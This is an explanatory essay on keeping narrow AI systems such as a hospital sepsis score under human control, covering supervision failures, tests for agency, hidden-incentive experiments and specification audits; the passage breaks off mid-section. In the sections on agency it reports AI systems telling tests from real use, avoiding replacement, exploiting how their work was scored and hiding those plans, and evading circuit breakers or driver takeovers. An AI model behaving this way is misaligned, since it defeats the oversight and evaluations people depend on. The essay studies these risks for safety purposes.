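# Keeping narrow, non-agentic AI systems under human control: how they fail and how to test them

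## What control means for a system without aims of its own

A narrow AI system does one job in one domain, such as reading chest X-rays, scoring hospital patients for risk, ranking videos, or telling a pilot which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Most such systems are also non-agentic, meaning they turn an input into an output and do not choose the output for its later effects on the world or on the people who oversee them. Such a system will not resist its operators, but they can still lose control of it if they specified the wrong task, if its patients differ from those it was tested on, or if the person monitoring it has stopped checking its output.

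### A hospital risk score

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of many hospitals, supplies a program that uses a patient's record to estimate their risk of developing sepsis. The first version was a penalised logistic regression on demographic, laboratory, radiology and medication data, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. The technique is old and simple, and it has the same working parts as most narrow systems.

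The program multiplies each item in the record (x₁, x₂ and so on) by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

This number is the score, which Epic shows on a larger scale. The weights b come from training. The developer collects the records of past patients and labels each with the answer the program should have given, which is whether the patient developed sepsis. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. ("Penalised" means that training also discourages large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample closely.) An image classifier has millions of weights and a far more complicated formula, but developers usually train it on labelled examples in much the same way.

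The score has no effect until someone at the hospital picks a threshold above which the software alerts a nurse or doctor. The software can then make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alert for a patient without sepsis, and a miss is a patient with sepsis whose score stays below the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and no setting eliminates both unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly. Earlier research on admitted patients, which the same paper cites, found that at standard thresholds the first version caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were right. For every 100 patients with sepsis, it flagged 33, missed 67, and raised about 240 false alarms.

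Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge a score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled the results of outside researchers, with a total cohort of 922,754, and reported an AUROC of 0.65.

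The second version does better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but it also reports that staff received a great many alerts, few of which were right. Both findings can hold because sepsis is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients develop it, and the score flags 16 of them and one in ten of the other 980. The ward then gets 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so about 14% of alerts are right.

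Real figures are close to this. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that 14.5% of patients flagged at a threshold of 25 went on to develop sepsis, and that the AUROC was 0.86 per hospital stay. But the software recalculates the score repeatedly during a stay. When each prediction was evaluated separately, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses receive alerts one at a time, so the per-prediction figures are closer to what they experience at work.

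### Two parts of control

A narrow system is under control if it behaves as its operators intend and they can notice when it deviates, then correct or stop it in time to prevent the worst effects.

A system can have some parts of control without the others. A hospital can switch off its sepsis score at any time. But if the score misses two thirds of cases, it does not behave as intended, and a hospital that never compares alerts with later diagnoses has no way of knowing there is a problem. According to the multicentre study, health systems often introduce such tools without validating them on their own patients. A hospital is also relying on luck if its score works well today but nobody could tell if it stopped doing so.

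Other writers define control differently. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at a conference, uses "control" only for monitoring and intervention after a system has been built. It counts getting the system to behave in the first place as development. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, a hospital can lose control while its software runs exactly as designed, for instance if doctors treat sepsis later because they are busy with false alarms. The definition is a useful reminder that the score is meant to help patients get treated in time, but it is too broad for testing a particular machine, since hospitals miss their goals for many reasons unrelated to software.

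Chin and colleagues' description of the control loop is more useful to the operator. They say the loop needs three working functions: sensing, decision-making and intervention. In the hospital, sensing means that somebody regularly compares alerts with diagnoses. Decision-making means that somebody has the authority to say that the results are no longer good enough. Intervention means that somebody can change the threshold or take the score out of use before many more patients are scored. Each function can fail while the others work. For example, an annual audit detects problems too late for most of the patients concerned.

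### Three meanings of "control problem"

The best-known control problem concerns superintelligence, a system that far outperforms people at every kind of mental work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how anyone could control such a system. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) follows this literature in dividing the proposed answers into capability control, which confines the system or adds off switches and tripwires, and motivational control, which aims for a system that does not want to do harm. He reports that most researchers regard capability control as a temporary measure at best. Control is difficult here because the system may act as an opponent, foreseeing what its overseers will do and working around them.

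In human factors, the branch of psychology that studies people working with machines, the control problem lies with the human supervisor. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account. The more advanced the automation, the more may depend on the supervisor, and the harder supervising becomes. The machine may work too fast or in too complicated a way for anyone to check its decisions one by one. Attention fades when almost nothing happens. People come to trust a system that is usually right and stop looking for its errors, which is called automation complacency. The skills needed to take over also decay through lack of use.

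Experiments on supervisors have shown that people become complacent only with systems that are reliable but imperfect; a system that fails often keeps them on their guard. The sepsis score creates a different problem. It gives 24 false alerts for every true one, and clinicians may become so used to false alarms that they stop responding. In both cases a person misses an error or warning they were supposed to catch, but the two problems need opposite remedies, and a hospital that calls for more vigilance in both cases has misunderstood them.

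Yampolskiy divides the control problem by type of system: narrow AI, artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, and AI that improves itself. He divides narrow AI into static systems and systems that keep learning, and adds that deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, are much easier to control. His example of a system that is easy to control is a tic-tac-toe program, which anyone can verify in the source code and which he calls fully controllable, explainable and safe.

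A tic-tac-toe program is easy to test because the rules completely define a correct move and a won game, and there are few positions to check. Nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, allow at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, so a programmer can check them all. A static sepsis score is just as deterministic, so it repeats any mistake whenever it gets the same inputs. But it is harder to test, because doctors can disagree on who had sepsis and nobody can list all the patients it will score.

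Yampolskiy then sets the easy cases aside, reasoning that a solution for the hardest case would also let people handle the simpler ones. This may be right for a series of increasingly capable agents, but not for the sepsis score, whose problems lie in labels, thresholds and ward routines. Proving that a superintelligence has the right goals would not solve problems like tired nurses leaving alerts unread.

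### Agency, not sentience

A system can resist its overseers when it selects outputs for what they will later bring about, including what the overseers will do. Popular accounts often place the decisive boundary at consciousness, but that is the wrong boundary for control, because a system can select outputs this way without feeling anything. Sentience, the capacity to feel something such as pain, would not let a system resist if all it ever did was compute one number from one medical record. Sentience would matter a great deal morally if a machine had it, but sentient AI remains hypothetical.

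The *Singapore Consensus* defines an AI agent as one that can plan to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents. People already use such agents daily for programming. In 2025, an AI agent finished among the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

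Brookings' commentary *The HAL dilemma* (2025) agrees that the debate over consciousness is a distraction, but it goes too far in calling all current AI systems "optimization engines" that pursue the goals people give them. The sepsis score was optimised only during training, when an algorithm searched for the weights that gave the smallest error. In use, the program multiplies and adds without searching for anything. An agent keeps searching while it works, for plans and for ways around obstacles, and this makes resistance possible. Some systems, especially recommenders, are hard to place in either group, and classifying them takes formal tests of agency.

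The difference changes what an operator may infer from ordinary safety work.

| Question | Non-agentic system | Agentic system |
|---|---|---|
| Does a test result carry over to use? | Yes, as far as the inputs in use resemble the test inputs | Not necessarily: the system may distinguish a test from real use and behave differently |
| Can operators rely on the off switch? | The system does nothing to prevent a shutdown, but the work it was doing still has to go somewhere | The system may act to avoid shutdown or replacement |
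| Do failures adapt to countermeasures? | No, though people around the system may adapt | They can: the system may find another route to the same end |
| Does a repair hold? | Until the data, the software or the setting change | It may hide the unwanted behaviour without removing its cause |

The point about tests has the best recent evidence. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, meaning that, given one record of each kind, a model would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time. The experiment measured only this ability, and a model that has it may not act on it. But evaluators already have to consider that it might. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*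 (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model remarked too often that it was being tested.

A sepsis score uses the same formula in the laboratory and on the ward, so the same record gives the same score. If its results get worse in use, the records, the formula or the way people measure success must have changed. An investigator can check each of these without having to consider whether the system behaved differently because it was being tested.

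The *Singapore Consensus* cites evidence that current systems have, in certain scenarios, used the limited means they had to avoid being replaced. It also describes a system that exploited weaknesses in how its programming work was scored. When the developer trained the system not to plan such exploits, it learned to hide its plans. By contrast, a flaw in a non-agentic system stays as it is until somebody finds it. Any adaptation comes from people. For example, spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter, so the filter's owner faces an intelligent opponent in the spammer rather than in the filter.

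### Easy to control, or perhaps impossible

The literature on narrow systems seems to contradict itself. The *Singapore Consensus* considers three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in its one domain but lacks autonomy and generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little generality or intelligence. The document describes both as "easy to control". According to it, even a future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because it would be good at only one thing. Human-factors researchers, however, have described the supervisor's problem as pernicious and perhaps intractable. Experts seem to suffer from it about as much as novices, and training does little to remove it.

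The *Singapore Consensus* and the human-factors view can both be right, because they answer different questions. The *Singapore Consensus* defines loss of control as advanced AI coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. A car that drives itself into a river has failed badly, but it doesn't meet that definition, because people can still recall the model and repair it. The human-factors question is whether the person behind the wheel would have noticed in time, which doesn't depend on whether the car has general abilities or can scheme against people.

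The human-factors claim also has stronger support, from decades of research. The *Singapore Consensus* deals with general-purpose AI, and its remark about lawn mowers explains a diagram. It offers no evidence on how well people supervise narrow machines. But the human-factors claim matters less for systems that make practically no errors, such as an automatic gearbox, because little harm results if nobody watches them. "Perhaps intractable" applies to the wide range of systems that are reliable enough for people to stop paying attention but not reliable enough to be left unsupervised.

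Older industries use the term "loss of control" even when no machine has escaped. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, found that in aviation it can mean an aircraft's deviation from its intended flight path, and in the car industry a rotation that takes the vehicle off the driver's intended path. For AI, they allow for "pure malfunctions", which involve no misaligned aims, and they expect these to occur even if the alignment problem is solved.

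The *Singapore Consensus* separates conventional monitoring and intervention from methods for very powerful systems that may undermine attempts to control them. The conventional methods work for many types of system, regardless of their scope or intelligence. They include filters, event logs, detectors for unusual behaviour, off switches, and overrides that replace a harmful output with a safe one. The methods for very powerful systems include containment, ways for weaker overseers to supervise stronger systems, and research on agents that accept correction. An operator of a sepsis score needs only the conventional methods, but these can still be difficult to implement. Even an off switch is hard to build when a system runs in many places at once, or when something else must take over a critical task such as driving the moment the system stops.

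### The case for ordinary safety engineering

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most sustained argument for relying on conventional methods. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They expect that having a human approve every decision would lead to rubber-stamping or to losing to less careful competitors, but they see many proven techniques between that and leaving safety to the machine. Auditors can assess a system before and during use, fail-safes can put it into a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers can halt it when it crosses a set limit. Operators can also restrict its access to what the task requires, duplicate critical components, and make its actions reversible.

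Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI systems are much easier to control if they will not be meaningfully more capable than people who themselves work with AI. Whether this premise holds for future general systems is disputed, but it hardly matters for narrow ones. In their example of nuclear reactor control, engineers build tightly limited automatic tools for the parts that need superhuman speed. These tools do their job better than any human could, but people still control the reactor as a whole.

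Brookings objects that the familiar safeguards were designed for familiar kinds of products. Approval modeled on drug regulation relies on a product staying the same, whereas agentic systems adapt after release. Circuit breakers on stock exchanges worked against mindless algorithms, but an agent might learn to avoid triggering them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception by AI systems an important but manageable engineering problem, and point out that defenders can also use AI and can examine the inside of the system. This dispute is about agents, and Brookings accepts that safeguards can work on mindless algorithms. Its concern about adaptation still applies to any narrow system that its owner retrains or updates, because the approval covers only the version that somebody tested.

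A writer in Prospect who is otherwise sympathetic to the idea of AI as normal technology worries that the word "normal" suggests AI behaves as understandably as earlier technology. His evidence is the chatbot Grok, which malfunctioned for about a day. Narayanan and Kapoor have since explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their thesis is about how AI and society affect each other, not about sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. The worry also has some force for narrow systems. Anyone who has the weights of a logistic regression can inspect it, but a hospital using a proprietary product may not have them. An image classifier with millions of weights is hard for even its maker to understand.

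The weaker part of the case is the step from having methods to using them. Hospitals could have audited their sepsis scores from the start, but often did not. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves name social media as a field where market pressure was arguably insufficient and regulators were slow, partly because it is hard to trace a harm back to a recommendation algorithm. Most of the engineering needed to control narrow AI already exists, but someone still has to pay to use it and have the authority to act on the findings.

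### Where control of a narrow system fails

There are five places to look, and the sepsis score can fail in each.

The specification, the statement of what the system should do, may be wrong. Suppose a developer labels patients as septic if a doctor treated them for sepsis. The score then predicts which patients doctors will treat, so it will miss the ones they overlook, even though the hospital wanted the score to find those patients.

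A model may have learned a pattern that does not hold in use. Narayanan and Kapoor report that one of the inputs to Epic's sepsis tool was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. In the test data this was an excellent sign of sepsis, because the doctor had already recognised it. On the ward, an alert that depends on the prescription comes too late to help.

The supervisor may not act, whether from too much trust in a good system or from weariness with a bad one.

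A system's alerts may distort the evidence used to judge it. If an early alert prompts a doctor to treat a patient and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. If the developer later retrains the score on such records, training will lower the scores of the kind of patients the alerts had helped.

The fallback, whatever takes over when the system stops, may exist only on paper. A hospital that has relied on the score for years can still switch it off in a minute, but the nurses who used to screen patients by hand may have left, and their replacements may never have done it.

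## How to check that a system is narrow and non-agentic

Most tests of a narrow system assume that it does not pursue effects on its own inputs or on the people who oversee it. Suppose a company judges a news recommender by how accurately it predicts which articles users will click. Accuracy may rise because the predictions have improved, or because the recommendations have driven away the users whose clicks were hard to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. An operator who looks only at accuracy will mistake such a change for an improvement in the software, so the operator needs to know whether the system pursues these effects before trusting the figure.

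Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and prevents the crash it predicted. A shift can also do harm even when the system does not select outputs to cause it, since accurate predictions can hurt the people they describe. At this stage the operator only has to find out whether the system, or the process that trains it, selects outputs because of the shift they cause.

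Narrowness is easier to check than non-agency. The operator lists every input the system can accept and every output it can produce, then confirms that software outside the model enforces both lists. For example, a sepsis-scoring system takes in one patient's record and returns one number. If the list of outputs includes "any text" or "any command", the system is not narrow, whatever its owner uses it for.

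### Would it act differently if its outputs had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a criterion for whether a system is agentic. An agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule that links what it observes to what it does, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would set other prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

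In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to notice, the mouse starts going left. The trials are needed because the test only works if the system can detect the change. The experimenters can then cut the link between the mouse's choice and where it ends up. A mouse that was choosing a direction to get the cheese will now stop responding to where the cheese is. If a system keeps adjusting even when its output affects nothing, it is adjusting for some reason other than to influence the outcome.

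Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where its boundary is drawn. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and its design process together meet the criterion. The same is true of most policies produced by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The policy stops adapting when training ends, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. An operator therefore has to apply the criterion both to the running software and to whatever updates it.

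### Three systems under the criterion

The first case is a classifier whose weights no longer change, such as the sepsis score. If the hospital began sending every high-scoring patient straight to intensive care, the formula would still return the same number for the same record. Including the training process in the check makes little difference, provided the developer used records from before the score came into use. Training optimizes for a small error on those records, but the predictions cannot alter them.

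If a recommender's owner retrains it every day on the latest clicks, each day's version is as fixed as the sepsis score, but that day's clicks shape the next version. If users developed a taste for extreme articles after seeing a few, the recommender would show different articles within days. The recommender and its daily retraining together adapt to how recommendations change people.

Kenton and colleagues found the same problem in a design that earlier researchers had considered safe. The design rewards a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Whether this works depends on how developers build the user model. They commonly fit it to past click data, which already reflect how recommendations changed people's opinions, so the policy still adapts to that influence. The diagram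 used in the original safety argument looks the same however the user model is built, so an operator who receives such an argument from a supplier should ask what data went into the model.

A language model can be agentic or non-agentic. Suppose a company uses one to mark complaints as "urgent" or "routine", and its code rejects any other output. The model can do far more than this, but the system around it is narrow. The model's weights do not change, which would normally be enough to call it non-agentic. Unlike a thermostat, however, a language model can respond to a description of new consequences. Kenton and colleagues point out that people are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them what has changed, and the same method should work here. The tester keeps the complaint the same, changes what the instructions say will happen to urgent complaints, and compares the labels. The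 tester also needs a control run with an irrelevant change of similar length, because language models sometimes react to wording alone. If the labels change with the stated consequences but not with the irrelevant text, the model is not basing its labels on the complaint alone.

Now suppose the company puts the same model in a loop, where software carries out the model's commands and feeds the results back to it. When a search command fails, the model reads the error message and tries another command. The system now adapts to the results of its actions, even though the model's weights have not changed. The company's earlier test of the classifier does not cover this use.

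### A unit test for hidden incentives

The criterion identifies the daily recommender as a risk, but it does not show whether retraining will lead the system to exploit its users. Krueger and colleagues built very small artificial problems to test which training methods produce this kind of behaviour. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the system's results, and revealed if the system would also learn that behaviour under the training method used. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden, and changing the training method can reveal it.

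In their supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average 0. The first has variance σ² and the second has variance 1, so an honest learner predicts 0 for both and pays, on average, σ² + 1 per step. But there is a loophole. Whenever the prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number loses all its variance at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. A prediction just above 0.5 for the second number costs

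1 + 0.5² = 1.25

and the first number then costs nothing. Manipulation therefore pays in the long run whenever σ² + 1 is more than 1.25, that is, whenever σ² exceeds 0.25. If σ² is 1, the honest learner pays 2 per step and the manipulator about 1.25.

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, passed the test. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the present error, which on average pulls the second prediction towards 0. Raising that prediction above 0.5 would reduce the error on the other number one step later, but the method doesn't use that later error to adjust the second prediction.

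The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. A learner whose second prediction happens to lie above 0.5 has a smaller loss, so the method copies it. Large populations often failed the test, and short intervals made failure more likely. The researchers had added only an outer loop, a process that selects among learners by their results, and left the loss function unchanged.

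A companion test uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step. The researchers set the learner to care only about the present reward, so it passes if it defects. Defection is the safe answer because a learner that ignores the future has no reason to reshape its surroundings. The basic learner passed, but population-based training again caused failures, even when it compared learners after every step. The researchers suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperation correlates with good results and selection favors it.

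Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, can fail in the same way without an outer loop. It failed in 10 of 30 runs, but only after the researchers had given it an artificial bad memory of defecting and a favourable starting state. It always passed with an ordinary start. This is weak evidence against Q-learning in practice, but it shows that setting a learner to ignore the future does not guarantee that it will.

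Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The researchers wrote the drift into the simulation, so the experiment does not measure how far real users drift, but it does show that selection among recommenders can speed the drift up. This extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so testers could miss it in a pilot of a weak early version.

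The researchers also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the next learner gets the benefit of any manipulation. In the unit tests this reduced manipulation to nearly the level of the basic learners, although with ten learners and the shortest interval they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation it had no noticeable effect on the drift, and it made learning worse for recommenders without population-based training. The researchers think this is because the copies become so different that a recommendation that is good in one is bad in another. Real groups of users differ from the start, so an operator should not rely on context swapping outside the laboratory.

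### A checklist for operators

An operator can answer most of the following questions from design documents and a conversation with the supplier.

- What can the output do without a person in between? A number on a screen changes nothing until somebody reads it. A number that automatically reorders a waiting list affects which patients the system sees next.
- What does the system remember from one case to the next? Without memory it is hard to carry out a plan that takes several steps. Memory can also sit outside the model, for instance in a patient record that contains yesterday's score.
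- Over what period does the objective count results? The error on a single prediction gives less reason to influence people than the hours they spend on a service over a month. A short period is not enough by itself, as the prisoner's dilemma test showed.
- Does the owner retrain the system on data that its own outputs have affected, and how often?
- Does anything select among versions by their results in use? This includes automatic tuning, and it includes a manager who runs five versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks.
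- Can the system call tools, run code or read the results of its own actions?

If the output only informs a person, nothing carries over between cases, and the developer trained and selected the model on fixed data, the operator can go on to ordinary testing. If the owner retrains the model on data its outputs have affected, or selects versions by their results in use, somebody should run the unit tests on the actual training code, including the outer loop. If the system can use tools, evaluators should test the whole loop as an agent. A supplier who later adds automatic tuning may change the answers to these questions without changing the model's stated purpose.

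### Automated driving

A self-driving car is narrow because it only drives, but it also plans and acts. Its planner compares possible paths by predicting what will happen on each. If the planner has information that the road is icy, the car brakes earlier. This makes the car an agent by Kenton and colleagues' criterion, at least with respect to the positions of vehicles over the next few seconds.

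The buyer wants this limited agency, and it does not mean that the car will scheme against its owner. Where a car has separate components, the network that recognises pedestrians is an ordinary classifier, and the operator can test it as one. The operator also needs to check whether what the planner optimises depends on the human supervisor. Kenton and colleagues analyse a model in which a person can override an agent's decisions, and find that the agent's best policy generally depends on how the override works. A planner that has no information about takeovers cannot adapt to them. But a developer might train the planner to avoid takeovers, or keep whichever software version has the fewest. Takeovers become rarer when the car drives better, but also when its mistakes are harder for the driver to notice, so selecting by this number alone would favour both kinds of car. A developer can avoid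 this by having someone review a sample of drives in which nobody took over.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

Kenton and colleagues' criterion gives only a yes or a no, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure. It is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. If a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction has an average log score of −0.50 and a coin flip has −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because consistent avoidance is not accidental either. A system that cannot affect the outcome scores 0.

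Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any such measure can be objective. One reason is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the same run fits all three. Another is that the calculation breaks down when there are several agents. If two mice compete for the cheese and watch each other, the best move for each depends on the other's, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Real recommenders have the same problem because publishers and advertisers adapt to them.

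They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is the weakest part of their case, because it rests on one experiment with artificial data, and they concede that the classifier may be at fault. They also used raw weights, while other researchers look at a network's activity as it processes an input.

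The objection about levels of detail is harder to answer, but it matters less for an operator's check than for a general theory of agency. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept measures of goal-directedness as practical aids, as long as people state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. They also recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations. An operator can find out by experiment whether a recommender's choices change when simulated users start reacting differently to extreme articles, without knowing what goal the recommender "really" has.

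The experiment covers only the effects that somebody thought to include. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can label a system differently depending on which variables are in the model. Their example is a learning system with two parts, one that acts and one that advises it. If an analyst models only the adviser as an agent, the system appears to have no incentive to influence its surroundings, although it does. The record of such a check should therefore name the effects the tester varied, as in "no response to changes in users' opinions", because others can't examine a finding recorded only as "not an agent".

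### Building a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Some researchers want to design systems without agency instead of testing for it afterwards. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without acting in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the safety of Scientist AI's central part, the predictor. "Disinterested" means that the predictor has no stake in the outcomes of its answers. It may predict what agents will do, and even the effects of its own answers, but training must never reward it for those effects.

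The design has three main elements. Software first rewrites the training data so that most texts become records of what somebody said. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes "this society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is flat", and the predictor must separately predict whether the claim is true. Training then pushes the predictor's answers towards the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of data and a starting set of beliefs. Finally, a guardrail estimates the harm an answer could do and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high.

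Under the rule for training, developers may not choose between versions of the predictor by how well they did after release, for example by keeping whichever recommender got the most clicks. This kind of selection caused the failures in Krueger and colleagues' tests. Developers may record the effects of past answers and add them to the data for a later training run, but only as observations for the predictor to explain. Daily retraining could meet the rule if it uses the data this way.

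The safety result is a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training loss, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one in a million predictors were dangerous and training multiplied that share by at most 100, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured C or R for a real system.

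The argument that both are small rests on assumptions. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated errors, such as underestimating a danger in query after query, and argue that few predictors would make such errors by chance. They also assume that training which ignores consequences will not favour those few by accident, and that nobody has tampered with the data or the starting beliefs. A critic may reply that training can produce a hidden optimiser with its own aims. Bengio and colleagues answer that its errors would still have to be coordinated and would therefore still be rare, but this relies on the same claim about rarity. They specify what rewriting the data must achieve, but do not give a finished method.

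The training rule is the useful part for operators of existing narrow systems, because anyone can check compliance with it today. The bound does not cover errors caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or agents that others build around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues note that a system can be agentic even if its predictor is not, as with the language model in the tool loop. A sepsis score could also satisfy every condition in the paper and still miss many cases because it was trained on data from the wrong patients.

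## Writing down what the system must do and must not do

Ordinary tests can show whether a narrow system does what its developers wrote down, but not whether they wrote down the right thing. The *Singapore Consensus* uses the engineers' terms for these two checks, verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?"). A sepsis score with a badly chosen label will pass every verification test that uses the same label, so somebody has to examine the specification itself.

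A specification for a narrow system has six parts, which are best written in this order because each depends on the earlier ones.

1. Name the decision: who will do what differently because of the output. "A nurse examines the patient within 15 minutes of an alert" is a decision. "Identify patients at risk" is not, because nobody could say how good a score has to be for that.
2. State the outcome people want, such as fewer deaths from sepsis, in words that do not mention the software.
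3. Choose a measurable target, the quantity that the training algorithm will fit. For example, the target could be whether the patient meets the hospital's clinical definition of sepsis within 12 hours. The target is nearly always a proxy, so the specification should also say where it and the outcome come apart.
4. Set the constraints, which INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, describes as limits on how a system can achieve its goals. The hospital might cap the number of alerts per nurse per shift. It might also forbid inputs, such as an antibiotic prescription, that exist only once a doctor suspects sepsis.
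5. Put a cost on each kind of error.
6. List the cases in which the system must abstain, meaning that it gives no answer and a named person takes over. If the training data contained only adults, the score should abstain on children.

It is tempting to start at step 3, with whatever the database happens to hold, and work out the rest later.

### Spending in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are scarce, so software scores patients to find those who need help most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the most widely used of these products at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, scores and training target, and the medical records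 of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

The software used a year of insurance claims, without any information on race, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Cost was a plausible target because saving money was part of the programme's purpose, insurers have good records of costs, and sicker people usually cost more. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used products, it also measured their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

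But equally ill people do not always cost the same. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons from earlier research. Poor patients have more trouble getting to a doctor even when they are insured, and Black patients often have less trust in the health system. In one trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor. Whatever the causes, software that predicts costs accurately will tend to rank Black patients below equally ill White patients. At the 97th percentile of the software's risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

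### How to repeat the audit

The method does not depend on anything particular to health care. An auditor needs the system's scores, the target it was trained on, and an outcome that training did not use. The auditor then compares people from different groups who have the same score. If Y is the outcome and R the score, the average of Y at each value of R should be the same for both groups:

E[Y | R, group A] = E[Y | R, group B]

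The auditor runs this comparison twice. The first run, with the training target as Y, shows whether the model fits its target equally well for both groups. The second, with the unused outcome as Y, shows whether the target was a good choice. In the care programme, the scores nearly passed on costs. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The scores clearly failed on illness, so the fault lay in the target, and a more accurate cost model would not have helped.

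The next step is to retrain on other targets, keep everything else the same, and see who gets selected. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. One model predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

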